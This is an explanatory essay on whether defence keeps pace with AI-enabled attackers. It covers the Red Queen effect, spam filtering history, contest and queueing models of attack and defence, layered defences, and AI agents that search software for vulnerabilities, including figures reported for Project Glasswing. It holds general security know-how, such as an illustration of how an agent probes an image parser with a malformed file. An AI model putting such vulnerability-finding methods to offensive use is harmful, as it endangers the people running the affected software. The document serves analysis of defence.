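# Relative and absolute progress in defence against AI-enabled attackers

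## What the Red Queen effect means in security

The Red Queen effect is a state in which attackers and defenders both keep improving while the outcome between them stays about the same. It can arise in computer security, fraud prevention and the moderation of online platforms, where attackers study the defences and look for ways round them. A bank can run much better fraud software than it did five years ago and still lose the same share of its customers' money, because the thieves have better software too. The name comes from a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is, and the term came to security from evolutionary biology.

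An email filter illustrates the effect. Suppose criminals send 1 million bad messages in a year and the filter catches 99% of them, so 10,000 reach users' inboxes. Over the next year, engineers cut the filter's failure rate tenfold, so that it catches 99.9%, but the criminals send 10 million messages. Again 10,000 get through, and users cannot tell that the filter has improved.

### Level, gap and harm

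Three quantities describe what happened to the filter, and each can change without the others. The *level* is the defender's performance, measured against a fixed test or in absolute terms. If the engineers save an archive of first-year messages and run every new version of the filter on it, the share each version catches is its level.

The *gap* is how well current defences perform against current attacks, with the resources of both sides stated. For the filter, it is the share of criminals' current messages that the filter catches, reported with what each side spends. It is harder to catch 99% of the mail from a gang that opens test accounts and rewrites each message until it gets through than 99% of the mail from someone who sends everybody the same template.

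*Harm* is the damage that reaches victims. It depends on the gap and on the number of attacks, and for the filter the arithmetic fits on one line:

messages delivered = messages sent × (1 − catch rate on current messages)

Delivered messages are only a rough stand-in for harm, since most recipients delete them and a few lose their savings.

| What changes after the first year | Catch rate on the archive (level) | Catch rate on current messages (gap) | Messages sent | Messages delivered (harm) |
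|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| The filter improves; criminals send ten times as much | 99.9% | 99.9% | 10 million | 10,000 |
| The filter improves; criminals disguise their messages better | 99.9% | 99% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| The filter stays the same; criminals send fewer, better-disguised messages | 99% | 95% | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| The filter and the messages stay the same; criminals send half as many | 99% | 99% | 500,000 | 5,000 |

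Greater volume and better disguise can both cancel the engineers' work, but they call for different responses. If the criminals kept up by sending more messages, the new filter works, and the engineers might look for ways to make sending more expensive. If they kept up through disguise, the engineers have spent a year improving the filter against messages that nobody sends any more. The archive score is 99.9% and the delivery count is 10,000 in both cases, so only the catch rate on current messages distinguishes them.

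Something close to this happened with email. Spam researchers Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) reported in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* that spam had grown from about 10% of all mail in 1998 to as much as 80%. Only a small fraction of it reached users, for whom it had become a steady annoyance. Meanwhile, the filters had changed a great deal. Microsoft's first filter learned from mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and its engineers then left it unchanged for many months. By 2007 more than 100,000 volunteers a day were labelling messages for Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, and newer learning algorithms could halve the spam that got past the early ones.

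The spammers had changed too. They were *adaptive attackers*, meaning attackers who know the defence and change their methods in response. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with numeric web codes, so that a reader saw the word "free" where the filter found only code. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the trick was easy to detect once engineers looked for it, and by 2004 its share had dropped to 0%. Over the same period, a harder-to-detect trick, splitting words with invisible tags, rose from 7% of spam to 15%. Some of Microsoft's new techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of release.

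Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or whether spammers were cycling through their tricks without making absolute progress. Simione and Nolfi's *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes the same ambiguity in simulated predator and prey robots, where a flat score can mean that neither population is improving or that both are.

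The stalemate did not last, at least for bulk spam. Virus Bulletin's *Different focus on spam needed* (2013) notes that global volume had fallen a lot since its peak in late 2008, while catch rates stayed generally high despite some small decreases. Accurate volume figures are hard to get, but if the trend is right, users were better off mainly because criminals were sending less. A post in Communications of the ACM makes a stronger case for the filters. It compares a 2003 study, which put the response rate to spam at 0.005%, with a 2008 study in which researchers infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and counted 28 sales from 350 million messages. The two studies may not have measured quite the same thing, and warier readers could explain part of the drop, but a fall of several hundredfold is hard to reconcile with spammers having kept pace with the filters.

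### From Lewis Carroll to computer security

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), the Red Queen makes Alice run with her until Alice is out of breath, but they are still under the tree where they started. The Queen explains that in her country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place".

Leigh Van Valen, a biologist at the University of Chicago, borrowed the Red Queen scene in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. Van Valen had gathered the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms (Digital Atlas of Ancient Life, *Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*) and found that a group's chance of dying out did not depend on how long it had already existed. Several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper, "A New Evolutionary Law". *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)* (Solé, 2022) reports that Van Valen then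 founded a journal and printed the paper as its first article.

Solé gives the mathematics. If a fixed fraction δ of species dies out in each million years, then of N₀ species that start together, the number left after t million years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−δt)

and half of them are gone after (ln 2)/δ million years. With δ at 0.1, that is about 7 million years, and a species that has already lasted 50 million years has the same prospects as one that appeared yesterday. On a graph with a logarithmic scale the survivors fall along a straight line, and Van Valen's pages of graphs mostly show such lines.

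This is odd, because natural selection should make old lineages better at surviving. Van Valen's answer was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are also evolving. Prey become faster or harder to see, predators become quicker or sharper-eyed, and neither ends up safer. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a reading of the hard-to-find original, explains that the hypothesis still allows species to improve over time. In terms of the email filter example, the level can rise for millions of years without any change in the chance of extinction.

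Biologists have disputed how often this happens. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) object that species mostly stay the same for very long periods, that other organisms are not important causes of extinction, and that one species' gain need not be another's loss, because the resources available to life are not fixed. They also built a small game in which three species push one another's traits up or down. Of the 64 possible arrangements, only three kept all three species changing in one direction indefinitely, and 53 ended in standstill or back-and-forth change for every species. This count is weak evidence about how often Red Queen races occur in nature, since it treats every arrangement as equally common and every push as equally strong. The game does show that exact cancellation needs particular conditions, and the same caution applies outside biology. Continuous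 adaptation is a safer assumption for spammers than for species in nature, though, because spammers watch which messages get through.

Security writers took up the image in the 2010s. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, included a diagram titled "Societal Pressure Red Queen Effect" in his book *Liars and Outliers*. *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (Mazurczyk et al., 2015) compares attackers and defenders to predators and prey and names Van Valen's hypothesis. It also criticises most defences for being static. This is worse than a Red Queen race, because a defender who stands still while attackers move loses ground.

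*The Red Queen theory of Internet security*, a blog post from about the same time by a Microsoft anti-spam engineer, states the idea most plainly. It lists a decade of better tools, including email authentication, multi-factor login and anti-malware products, alongside the huge data breaches at the retailers Target and Home Depot and at Sony. It concludes that companies run faster and faster to stay in the same place, though the engineer admits that working close to the problem may make it look worse than it is. The tools are evidence about the level of defence and the breaches are evidence about harm, but neither measures the gap between attackers and defenders. Breaches could have grown simply because companies were storing far more data.

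O'Reilly and colleagues (2020) give the example of Mirai, a network of hijacked machines that its operators used to flood websites with traffic. In their time series, the number of machines climbed before an attack, plummeted as defenders repelled it, and grew back after the operators adapted.

### Why AI sharpens the question

Some security technology helps only one side. Fingerprinting let the police identify a burglar who had already left, and it gave burglars nothing. Schneier describes this as an exception in *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (2012). More often, a new technology helps both sides and attackers adopt it sooner. A bank robber could buy a car and escape in it, while the police department had to decide that it needed a car, find the budget, choose a model and train its officers.

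AI models are more like the motorcar than the fingerprint, and the clearest example is the search for mistakes in software. A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use, such as one that makes a login page let in anyone who types a certain string of symbols. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists, so called because the software's makers have had no days to fix it.

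A model that finds vulnerabilities in source code works the same way for anyone who runs it. The software's maker can turn a finding into a patch, and an attacker can turn it into an exploit. But the maker has to write the patch, check that it breaks nothing and get it onto every machine, while the attacker needs only one machine that the patch has not reached.

Attackers and defenders can often use the same model. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how commercial services and open-source models are spreading access, which lowers the barrier for legitimate users and adversaries alike. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. So if a new model finds twice as many flaws as the last one,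 it is unclear whether defenders have gained on attackers without knowing who is running it, on what code, and how quickly the flaws are patched.

In formal models of contests, equal improvement by both sides cancels out only under fairly narrow conditions. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025), which deals with AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, argues that attackers have the advantage. When defenders train a detector, attackers learn to evade it, defenders retrain, and attackers evade it again. The paper treats this cycle as inherent in any defence that learns from examples. It also argues that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed everywhere and all the time and keep the system usable, lawful and affordable. The paper is right about the cycle but less convincing about who wins, because spam filters went through the same cycle and the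 response rate to spam still collapsed.

### The National Academies' assessment

A consultation published by the National Academies in June 2026 forecasts that attackers will gain in the near term and that defenders may gain later. The near-term forecast is based on AI being able to shorten the work of finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits and deceiving people more easily than that of monitoring systems, checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches. This defensive work is harder to shorten because it involves many people and a careless change can take down the system it was meant to protect.

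The longer-term case rests on defenders' view of their own systems, which attackers find difficult to copy. Much defence is currently episodic. An organisation runs a test, fixes what it finds and waits for the next test. The authors describe a future in which AI continuously looks for flaws, patches them and watches for intruders, using one up-to-date picture of the network. The better defenders can see their own infrastructure, the more they would gain from such a system. The National Academies say this depends on sustained investment and coordination. They do not expect restrictions on advanced models to be a substitute, because those may give defenders more time but are unlikely to last as capable models spread around the world.

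Paul England, one of the authors, said the task was to "shorten the interval between these two regimes" in a news release by Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. Nobody has estimated the length of that interval. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, an interviewer asked another author, Nadya Bliss, how long defences would take to catch up. Bliss gave no figure and said it depended on coordination, public-private partnership and incentives.

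A figure would be hard to defend in any case because, according to the consultation, there are "no widely accepted frameworks" for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they change, and the capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure them. This somewhat weakens the consultation's own forecast that attackers will gain first, which is an inference from how the two kinds of work are organised. Without an agreed measure, it would be hard to tell when the advantage had passed to defenders. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* (2025), Schneier conceded that the constant question of who is winning on the internet had only ever got a "hand-wavy" answer, and welcomed a first attempt by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain to assemble the data.

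## When equal improvement cancels out and when it does not

In the email example, the better filter and the extra messages cancelled exactly because the number delivered equals the number sent multiplied by the filter's failure rate. In other contests, equal improvement by both sides can leave the outcome unchanged, let the side already ahead win, or help attackers at first and defenders later.

Economists study this with a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the efforts of two opponents into each one's chance of winning. They first used these formulas for lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a favour from government, but lawsuits, elections and wars have the same structure.

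### Two formulas that disagree

Call the attacker's effort a and the defender's effort d. Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out two ways of relating them. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls the older one the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock had introduced. The attacker's chance of winning is

p = a^m / (a^m + d^m)

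where m sets how strongly an advantage in effort counts. When m is 1, an attacker who supplies a quarter of the total effort wins a quarter of the time. Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where k does the same job as m. Here the only thing that matters is how far one side's effort exceeds the other's. Both formulas give each side a 50% chance when efforts are equal.

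Suppose the attacker's effort is 1, the defender's is 3, and both m and k are 1.

| Change | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Attacker wins, ratio form | Attacker wins, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 3 | 25% | 12% |
| Both double their effort | 2 | 6 | 25% | 2% |
| Both add 1 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 12% |

Doubling both sides changes nothing in the ratio form, but in the difference form it widens the defender's lead from 2 to 4 and leaves the attacker with almost no chance. If the attacker had started ahead, with 3 against 1, doubling would have raised the attacker's chance from 88% to 98%. Adding the same amount to each side has no effect in the difference form, but in the ratio form it helps whoever is behind. So even if both sides have improved equally, we can't tell whether their relative position has changed unless we know how the contest works.

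The ratio form equals 1 / (1 + e^(m(ln d − ln a))), which is the difference form with effort replaced by its logarithm. The two formulas therefore differ partly in the units used for effort. That is awkward for AI, because capability has no natural unit. A model that finds twice as many flaws as the last one could count as twice as good or as one step better, and the two descriptions lead to different forecasts.

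Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited battles on open ground, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the difference form suited fights with refuges, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. The difference form also gives a side that makes no effort some chance of winning. In the example, an attacker who does nothing wins 5% of the time under the difference form and never under the ratio form. Computer security has features of both. An attacker who does nothing breaks into nothing, as in the ratio form, but a defender who does nothing may escape because nobody bothers to attack, as in the difference form.

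Hirshleifer also mentions, and then leaves out, the possibility that one side's effort is worth more than the other's. Putting it back is easy. If α is the value of a unit of the attacker's effort and β is the value of a unit of the defender's, then the ratio form becomes

p = (αa)^m / ((αa)^m + (βd)^m)

If a new AI tool multiplies α and β by the same number, its effects cancel out completely. This is the purest form of the Red Queen effect, and a common way of talking about security implicitly assumes it. The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote a definition under which an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defence faces a balance of 3:1. As they point out, a single ratio like this implies that $6 million would be just enough to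 beat $2 million, and that assumption needs checking.

### Attackers who wear down the defence

Hirshleifer's formulas also keep the two efforts separate. In practice attackers spend much of their effort on making the defender's tools work less well, as spammers did when they learned to write around Hotmail's filter. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this to the ratio form. The chance of a breach becomes

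q = q₀h(a) / (q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)·d·s))

where q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests in AI, and a and d are now their investments in it. The function h(a) is the extra power that AI gives to attacks. The function δ(a) is what a unit of defensive AI is worth, and it falls as attackers invest more. The last term, s, scales how useful the defender's investment is, and with many systems to protect it depends on how well warning signs in one place help to catch attacks in another.

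A made-up example shows what the extra term does. Suppose q₀ is 20%, h(a) is √(1+a), δ(a) is 1/(1+a), s is 1, and both sides always invest the same amount. The chance of a breach is 19% when each invests 1, 22% at 3, 28% at 8 and 34% at 15. Equal investment helps the defender slightly at first and then increasingly helps the attacker, because d/(1+a) stays below 1 while h(a) keeps growing. Other choices for the two functions would give other paths, so the effect of equal investment depends on how fast detectors lose their value as attackers adapt to them, which has to be measured from data.

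Bono shows that, under certain conditions, the race between attackers and defenders settles at the same point wherever it starts. If attackers can do little to degrade the defence, AI-assisted attacks become unprofitable and attackers abandon them. If attackers can degrade it quickly, both sides end up spending heavily indefinitely.

Defenders can offset the attackers' advantage by sharing information. A large company has to protect many places, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and an attacker can try any of them. If a warning sign in one place fully informs detection in all the others, the number of places doesn't matter. If it informs none of them, the defender's effort achieves almost nothing in each place as it is spread more and more thinly. This also suggests that companies will spend too much on outdoing one another, since an attacker who finds one company well defended moves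 on to the next, and too little on pooling what they know. Bono bases this last point on the general economics of public goods and has not proved it for a model with many defenders.

### Searching for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws in the same software. Suppose the software has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker as a zero-day only if the defender has missed it, and the chance of that is (N − D)/N. So the attacker ends up with

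A × (N − D) / N

zero-days on average. If each side finds the same share s of the flaws, then A and D both equal sN, and the formula simplifies to N·s(1−s).

| Share of 100 flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker keeps if the defender fixes all it finds | Flaws the attacker keeps if the defender fixes half of what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 16 | 18 |
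| 40% | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 42 |
| 80% | 80 | 16 | 48 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the attacker gains 8 zero-days when both sides go from finding 20% of the flaws to 40%, and then loses those 8 when both go from 40% to 80%. The attacker has the most zero-days when each side finds half of the flaws.

Two people who search a large space at random mostly find different things. As their searches cover more of the space, fewer places remain that only one of them has searched. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. Half a wall is of little use because attackers can go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts along its eastern border, stopped short of the border with Belgium, and Germany took advantage of that gap when it invaded in the Second World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders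 would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Some contests never reach the turning point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target. A missile then gets past both 9% of the time. If 10 missiles come in, 0.9 get through on average, and if 100 come in and the ship fires 200 interceptors, 9 get through. The harm grows tenfold even though both sides have grown by the same factor. To do better, the defence would need far more interceptors in the air, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this would work because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

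Whether software is more like the wall or the ship depends on three assumptions that Garfinkel and Dafoe state explicitly: nobody adds new flaws during the search, each side's finds are unrelated to the other's, and twice the effort finds twice as many flaws until none are left. They report that the pattern still holds when they relax these assumptions one at a time. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. If both ran the same AI model and it found the same flaws in the same order, equal effort would leave the attacker with no flaws to exploit. How often two searchers find the same flaw has to be measured.

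Two other simplifications matter more, and both make the defender's position look better than it is. One is counting zero-days, when an attacker may need only one. For such an attacker, 16 zero-days are as good as 24, and every row of the table makes it practically certain that the attacker has at least one. If flaws are found independently of one another, the attacker's chance of having at least one zero-day among 100 flaws falls below half only when each side finds more than 99% of the flaws.

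Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes a similar point in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Lohn imagines a defender who has prepared for a million possible attacks and a weaker attacker who knows only a thousand. If both drew their lists at random, the attacker needs only one attack that is missing from the defender's list. But if the stronger side always finds everything that the weaker side finds, the defender has prepared for every attack the attacker knows.

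The other simplification is that the defender fixes whatever it finds. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defence that is updated after each round of attacks. For the simplification to hold there, a reported flaw must be repaired by the next round, and later changes must not undo the repair. Neither is guaranteed. For example, a detector can correctly identify a flaw that has no effective patch. The last column of the table assumes that only half of the defender's finds lead to a fix. The attacker then keeps 18, then 32, then 42, then 48, and the number never starts to fall. In general, if the defender fixes a fraction f of what it finds, the attacker does best when each side finds a share 1/(2f) of the flaws. Better searching on both sides can therefore start to favour the defender only if the defender fixes more than half of what it finds.

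### Flaws that wait for a patch

Patching also takes time, and attackers can exploit a flaw until it is patched. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat the open flaws in a piece of software as a queue. Flaws join when somebody creates or discovers them and leave when a defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. The more flaws are open, the more attackers exploit.

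In an example from Yun and colleagues, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes arrivals, patching and exploitation all four times faster, the usual number of open flaws stays the same, but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. If AI speeds up arrivals and exploitation but not patching, attackers exploit 13.23.

About 41% of flaws end in an exploit both before and after the equal speed-up, so each flaw is still as likely to be patched in time. The gap stays the same, but the harm quadruples because there are four times as many flaws. When defenders don't speed up, the share of flaws that end in an exploit rises to 66%.

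Much of this depends on the assumption that AI brings new flaws four times as fast. That could happen if AI writes far more code or uncovers old flaws faster. But if 5 flaws still arrived and patching sped up to 10, the queue would nearly empty. Yun and colleagues' queue closely reproduced the backlog in records of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. This is good evidence for using a queue, but not for the assumption that AI multiplies each rate by four.

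Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add the possibility that attackers attract more attackers, as might happen when word of a flaw gets around. They compare three rates:

- the net growth of the attackers working on a flaw, which is the rate at which each one draws in others minus the rate at which each one finishes and leaves
- the rate at which defenders discover a flaw
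- the defenders' spare patching capacity, which is how many flaws they can patch in a week minus how many arrive

The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their patching rate, so fast patching does not make up for slow discovery.

Equal improvement does not cancel out when the rates being compared include subtracted terms that stay fixed. Suppose each attacker draws in others at a rate of 3 a week and leaves at a rate of 2, for a net growth rate of 1. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5 a week and can patch 10 a week when 8 arrive, which leaves spare capacity of 2. The defence holds because the attackers' growth is below both the discovery rate and the spare capacity. Now suppose AI doubles the rate at which attackers draw in others, the discovery rate and the patching capacity. The attackers'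 net growth rises from 1 to 4 because they still leave at a rate of 2, and spare patching capacity rises from 2 to 12 because 8 flaws still arrive each week. Discovery only doubles, to 3, so the attackers' growth now exceeds it and the defence fails. In Cosandal and colleagues' numerical example, the defence also fails because discovery is too slow, even though patching has improved enough.

Even if the average number of exploits per flaw is infinite, most flaws would suffer few. A small number that go unnoticed or unpatched for a very long time would drag the average up without limit. In reality, the limited number of criminals would keep it finite. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw as it ages, and there the average stays finite. The practical advice is more robust than the infinite average. For a fixed total of discovery and patching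 rates, a defender does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. With a total of 20 and 8 new flaws a week, that means a discovery rate of 6 and a patching rate of 14.

### Layers of defence

Defenders rarely rely on one barrier. An intruder may have to get past a spam filter, a password, an antivirus program and somebody watching for odd behaviour. Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, 2026) works out how well such layers hold up when AI lets attackers make vastly more attempts.

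Let q be the chance that one layer fails to stop one attempt. An attempt gets past all L layers with probability q^L, so the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q^L)^n

Suppose each layer of defence fails 10% of the time. With three layers, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, and an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. With 10,000 attempts, success is nearly certain. A fourth layer brings the chance back to 63%, cancelling the tenfold increase in attempts, and a fifth would cancel another.

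Weaker layers each offset less of an increase in attempts, but the pattern is the same. Lohn gives an example in which each layer fails 43% of the time and ten layers keep the chance of a breach from five attempts at 0.1%. By the same formula, about 25 layers would do this for a million attempts, so 2.5 times as many layers offset 200,000 times as many attempts.

Lohn also considers layers that are only meant to slow intruders down until somebody notices them. If intruders move twice as fast and defenders notice them twice as fast, the chance that any one intrusion succeeds stays the same. But intruders who finish sooner can try again sooner, so more intrusions succeed each month. A few extra layers also make up for this increase.

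All of this assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the next one's chance of working. In most mass attacks today, attempts are far from independent. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, uses the same trick every time, so its copies tend to all fail or all succeed against a given target. Ten thousand copies are therefore little more likely to succeed than one, and three layers would probably stop them. AI could remove this advantage for defenders by making every attempt different.

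Attackers could also need fewer attempts if they learn from earlier ones. Suppose that once an intruder has found a way past a layer, it stays open to that intruder. Lohn's formula for the number of attempts needed is then L(1−q)/q, where L is the number of layers and q is the chance that a layer fails. If each layer fails 10% of the time, the intruder needs 27 attempts for three layers and 36 for four. The fourth layer adds 9 attempts, compared with 9,000 when attempts are independent.

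Detection saves the defender in this case. If each attempt has a 5% chance of giving the intruder away, about a quarter of intruders get past three layers unnoticed, and about a sixth get past four. That is a poor defence against large numbers of intruders. Lohn's example of a good defence has 15 layers, each taking an average of 20 attempts to break, with the same 5% chance of detection. It keeps the chance that any of 100,000 separate attackers gets through below 5%. Doubling any one of the detection rate, the number of layers or the attempts needed per layer cuts that chance to about one in 100 million. These results require defenders who catch an intruder to repair everything the intruder has broken, for example by resetting passwords and patching software.

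The layers have to be independent too. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 finds a way past all of them at once, perhaps by stealing an administrator's password. Then at least one of 10,000 attempts is nearly certain to succeed, whether there are 4 layers or 40. Lohn's 2025 survey gives reasons to expect shared weaknesses. Many organisations depend on the same software libraries and a few security suppliers, and if a few AI systems come to write most code, the same mistake could turn up everywhere. Developers could tell AI systems to vary their work, which might make shared weaknesses rarer than they are now. Some systems have hardly any layers. The 2014 Heartbleed flaw, for example, let attackers read private information directly from web servers.

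Extra layers can keep up with exponential growth in attacks when the layers fail for different reasons and intruders can't hold on to their progress. Even then, each layer may slow people down, annoy them or cost money, which the formula leaves out.

### Whose effort, and at what

The formulas all treat attack and defence as a single contest, but Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar who studies technology and security, argues in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) that an offence-defence balance exists only for particular operations, with particular goals, between particular adversaries. Stealing a database is usually cheap, but breaking a machine through its computers costs more because the attacker has to understand the machine.

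Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment plants. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Much of the expense went on learning how engineers ran the centrifuges, which they mostly hadn't written down. Skilled labour was the main cost on both sides, and AI may since have made some of it cheaper, such as the search for zero-days. It is less clear that AI helps with unwritten knowledge. The case therefore supports Slayton's objection better than it supports any lasting advantage for defenders. Slayton also warns against looking only at cost, because attackers will pay a high price for a goal they value enough.

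Lohn's 2025 survey reaches a similar view. It collects nine reasons to think that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine to think that defenders do, then lists 44 expected effects of AI on them, which point in different directions. Copying files and encrypting disks already happen at machine speed, so AI will hardly accelerate them. Finding flaws and working out how an unfamiliar program operates are slow, so AI could accelerate them a lot. Defenders can run a large model on their own servers and let it read everything, while an intruder inside the network has to use a small model or send data out and risk being noticed. Lohn acknowledges that these judgements are preliminary, and nobody has weighed the 44 effects against one another.

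Two sides with the same AI tool may improve by very different amounts. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* explains that an attack has many steps and that speeding up one of them moves the bottleneck to another. Suppose a break-in to a company's network takes 40 hours, with 10 spent finding a way in and 30 spent exploring the network and laundering the money. A tool that finds the way in ten times faster cuts the total to 31 hours, so the attacker can carry out about 30% more attacks. The defender's work also has bottlenecks, such as testing a patch before installing it. In the ratio form, a tenfold better tool might raise the attacker's a by 30% and the defender's d by 10%, so the attacker would gain an advantage even though both sides' tools improved equally.

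Attackers may also use less effort than they could. Every attack risks revealing a technique that defenders will then block, and some criminals and governments hold back for fear of prosecution or retaliation. The formulas with fixed numbers of attempts leave out this restraint, which cheap AI tools could weaken by giving serious capabilities to people with less to lose.

Defenders can start first, an advantage that none of these models includes. A company can search its own software before release, when outsiders usually can't. If it finds and fixes 80 of 100 flaws, only 20 are left for the two sides to race to find. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, an equally capable attacker could then expect to keep at most 5 zero-days, compared with 25 if the company had released the software without searching it.

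## Attackers and defenders searching for the same software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe attackers and defenders searching the same software for flaws. This has become a fair description of how people look for vulnerabilities, now that both sides can use AI agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks with many steps.

### How an AI agent finds a flaw

Suppose an agent has the source code of a program that displays images. It reads the part that opens a file and sees that the program reserves memory according to the width and height written in the file, without checking that those numbers make sense. It guesses that a file with an enormous width would make the program reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. The agent makes such a file and opens it in the program. If the program crashes in the expected place, the guess was right. If not, the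 agent alters the file or moves on to another part of the code.

Some flaws cause no crash, so an agent has to prove them another way, for example by getting past a login page without a password. Proof matters because a language model can produce any number of plausible guesses, and someone has to check the untested ones. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described real vulnerabilities.

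That figure comes from *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities. According to the review, which draws on more than 50,000 sources, agents could first find flaws and prove them real without human help in mid-2025. By August of that year, the best were as reliable as an expert, with roughly nine in ten of their findings holding up. Agents could write sound patches unaided by October 2025, but they did not match experts until September 2026, when OpenAI's repair service for partners had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes. Some of that delay may be due to missing data, since few developers publish how many of their patches hold up.

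### What the 2026 models have found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations early access through a programme named Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and reported that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

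After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

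Outsiders can check little of this. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, nothing appears in Anthropic's public records, as the German trade publication KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Anthropic does publish counts for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

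| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The rows aren't exact successive stages, because the reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. Still, the model produces candidates far faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names the company's shortage of human reviewers as the bottleneck and offers free regular scans to any project that signs up.

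The small number of patches has made some observers suspicious. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier called the data fishy and objected that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, has examined the records in more detail, and Garrity's best-supported complaint is about severity. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported in September that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Anthropic's own May figures also suggest that the model overrates severity, since reviewers agreed with its rating for 62% of the 1,752 findings it had rated high or critical.

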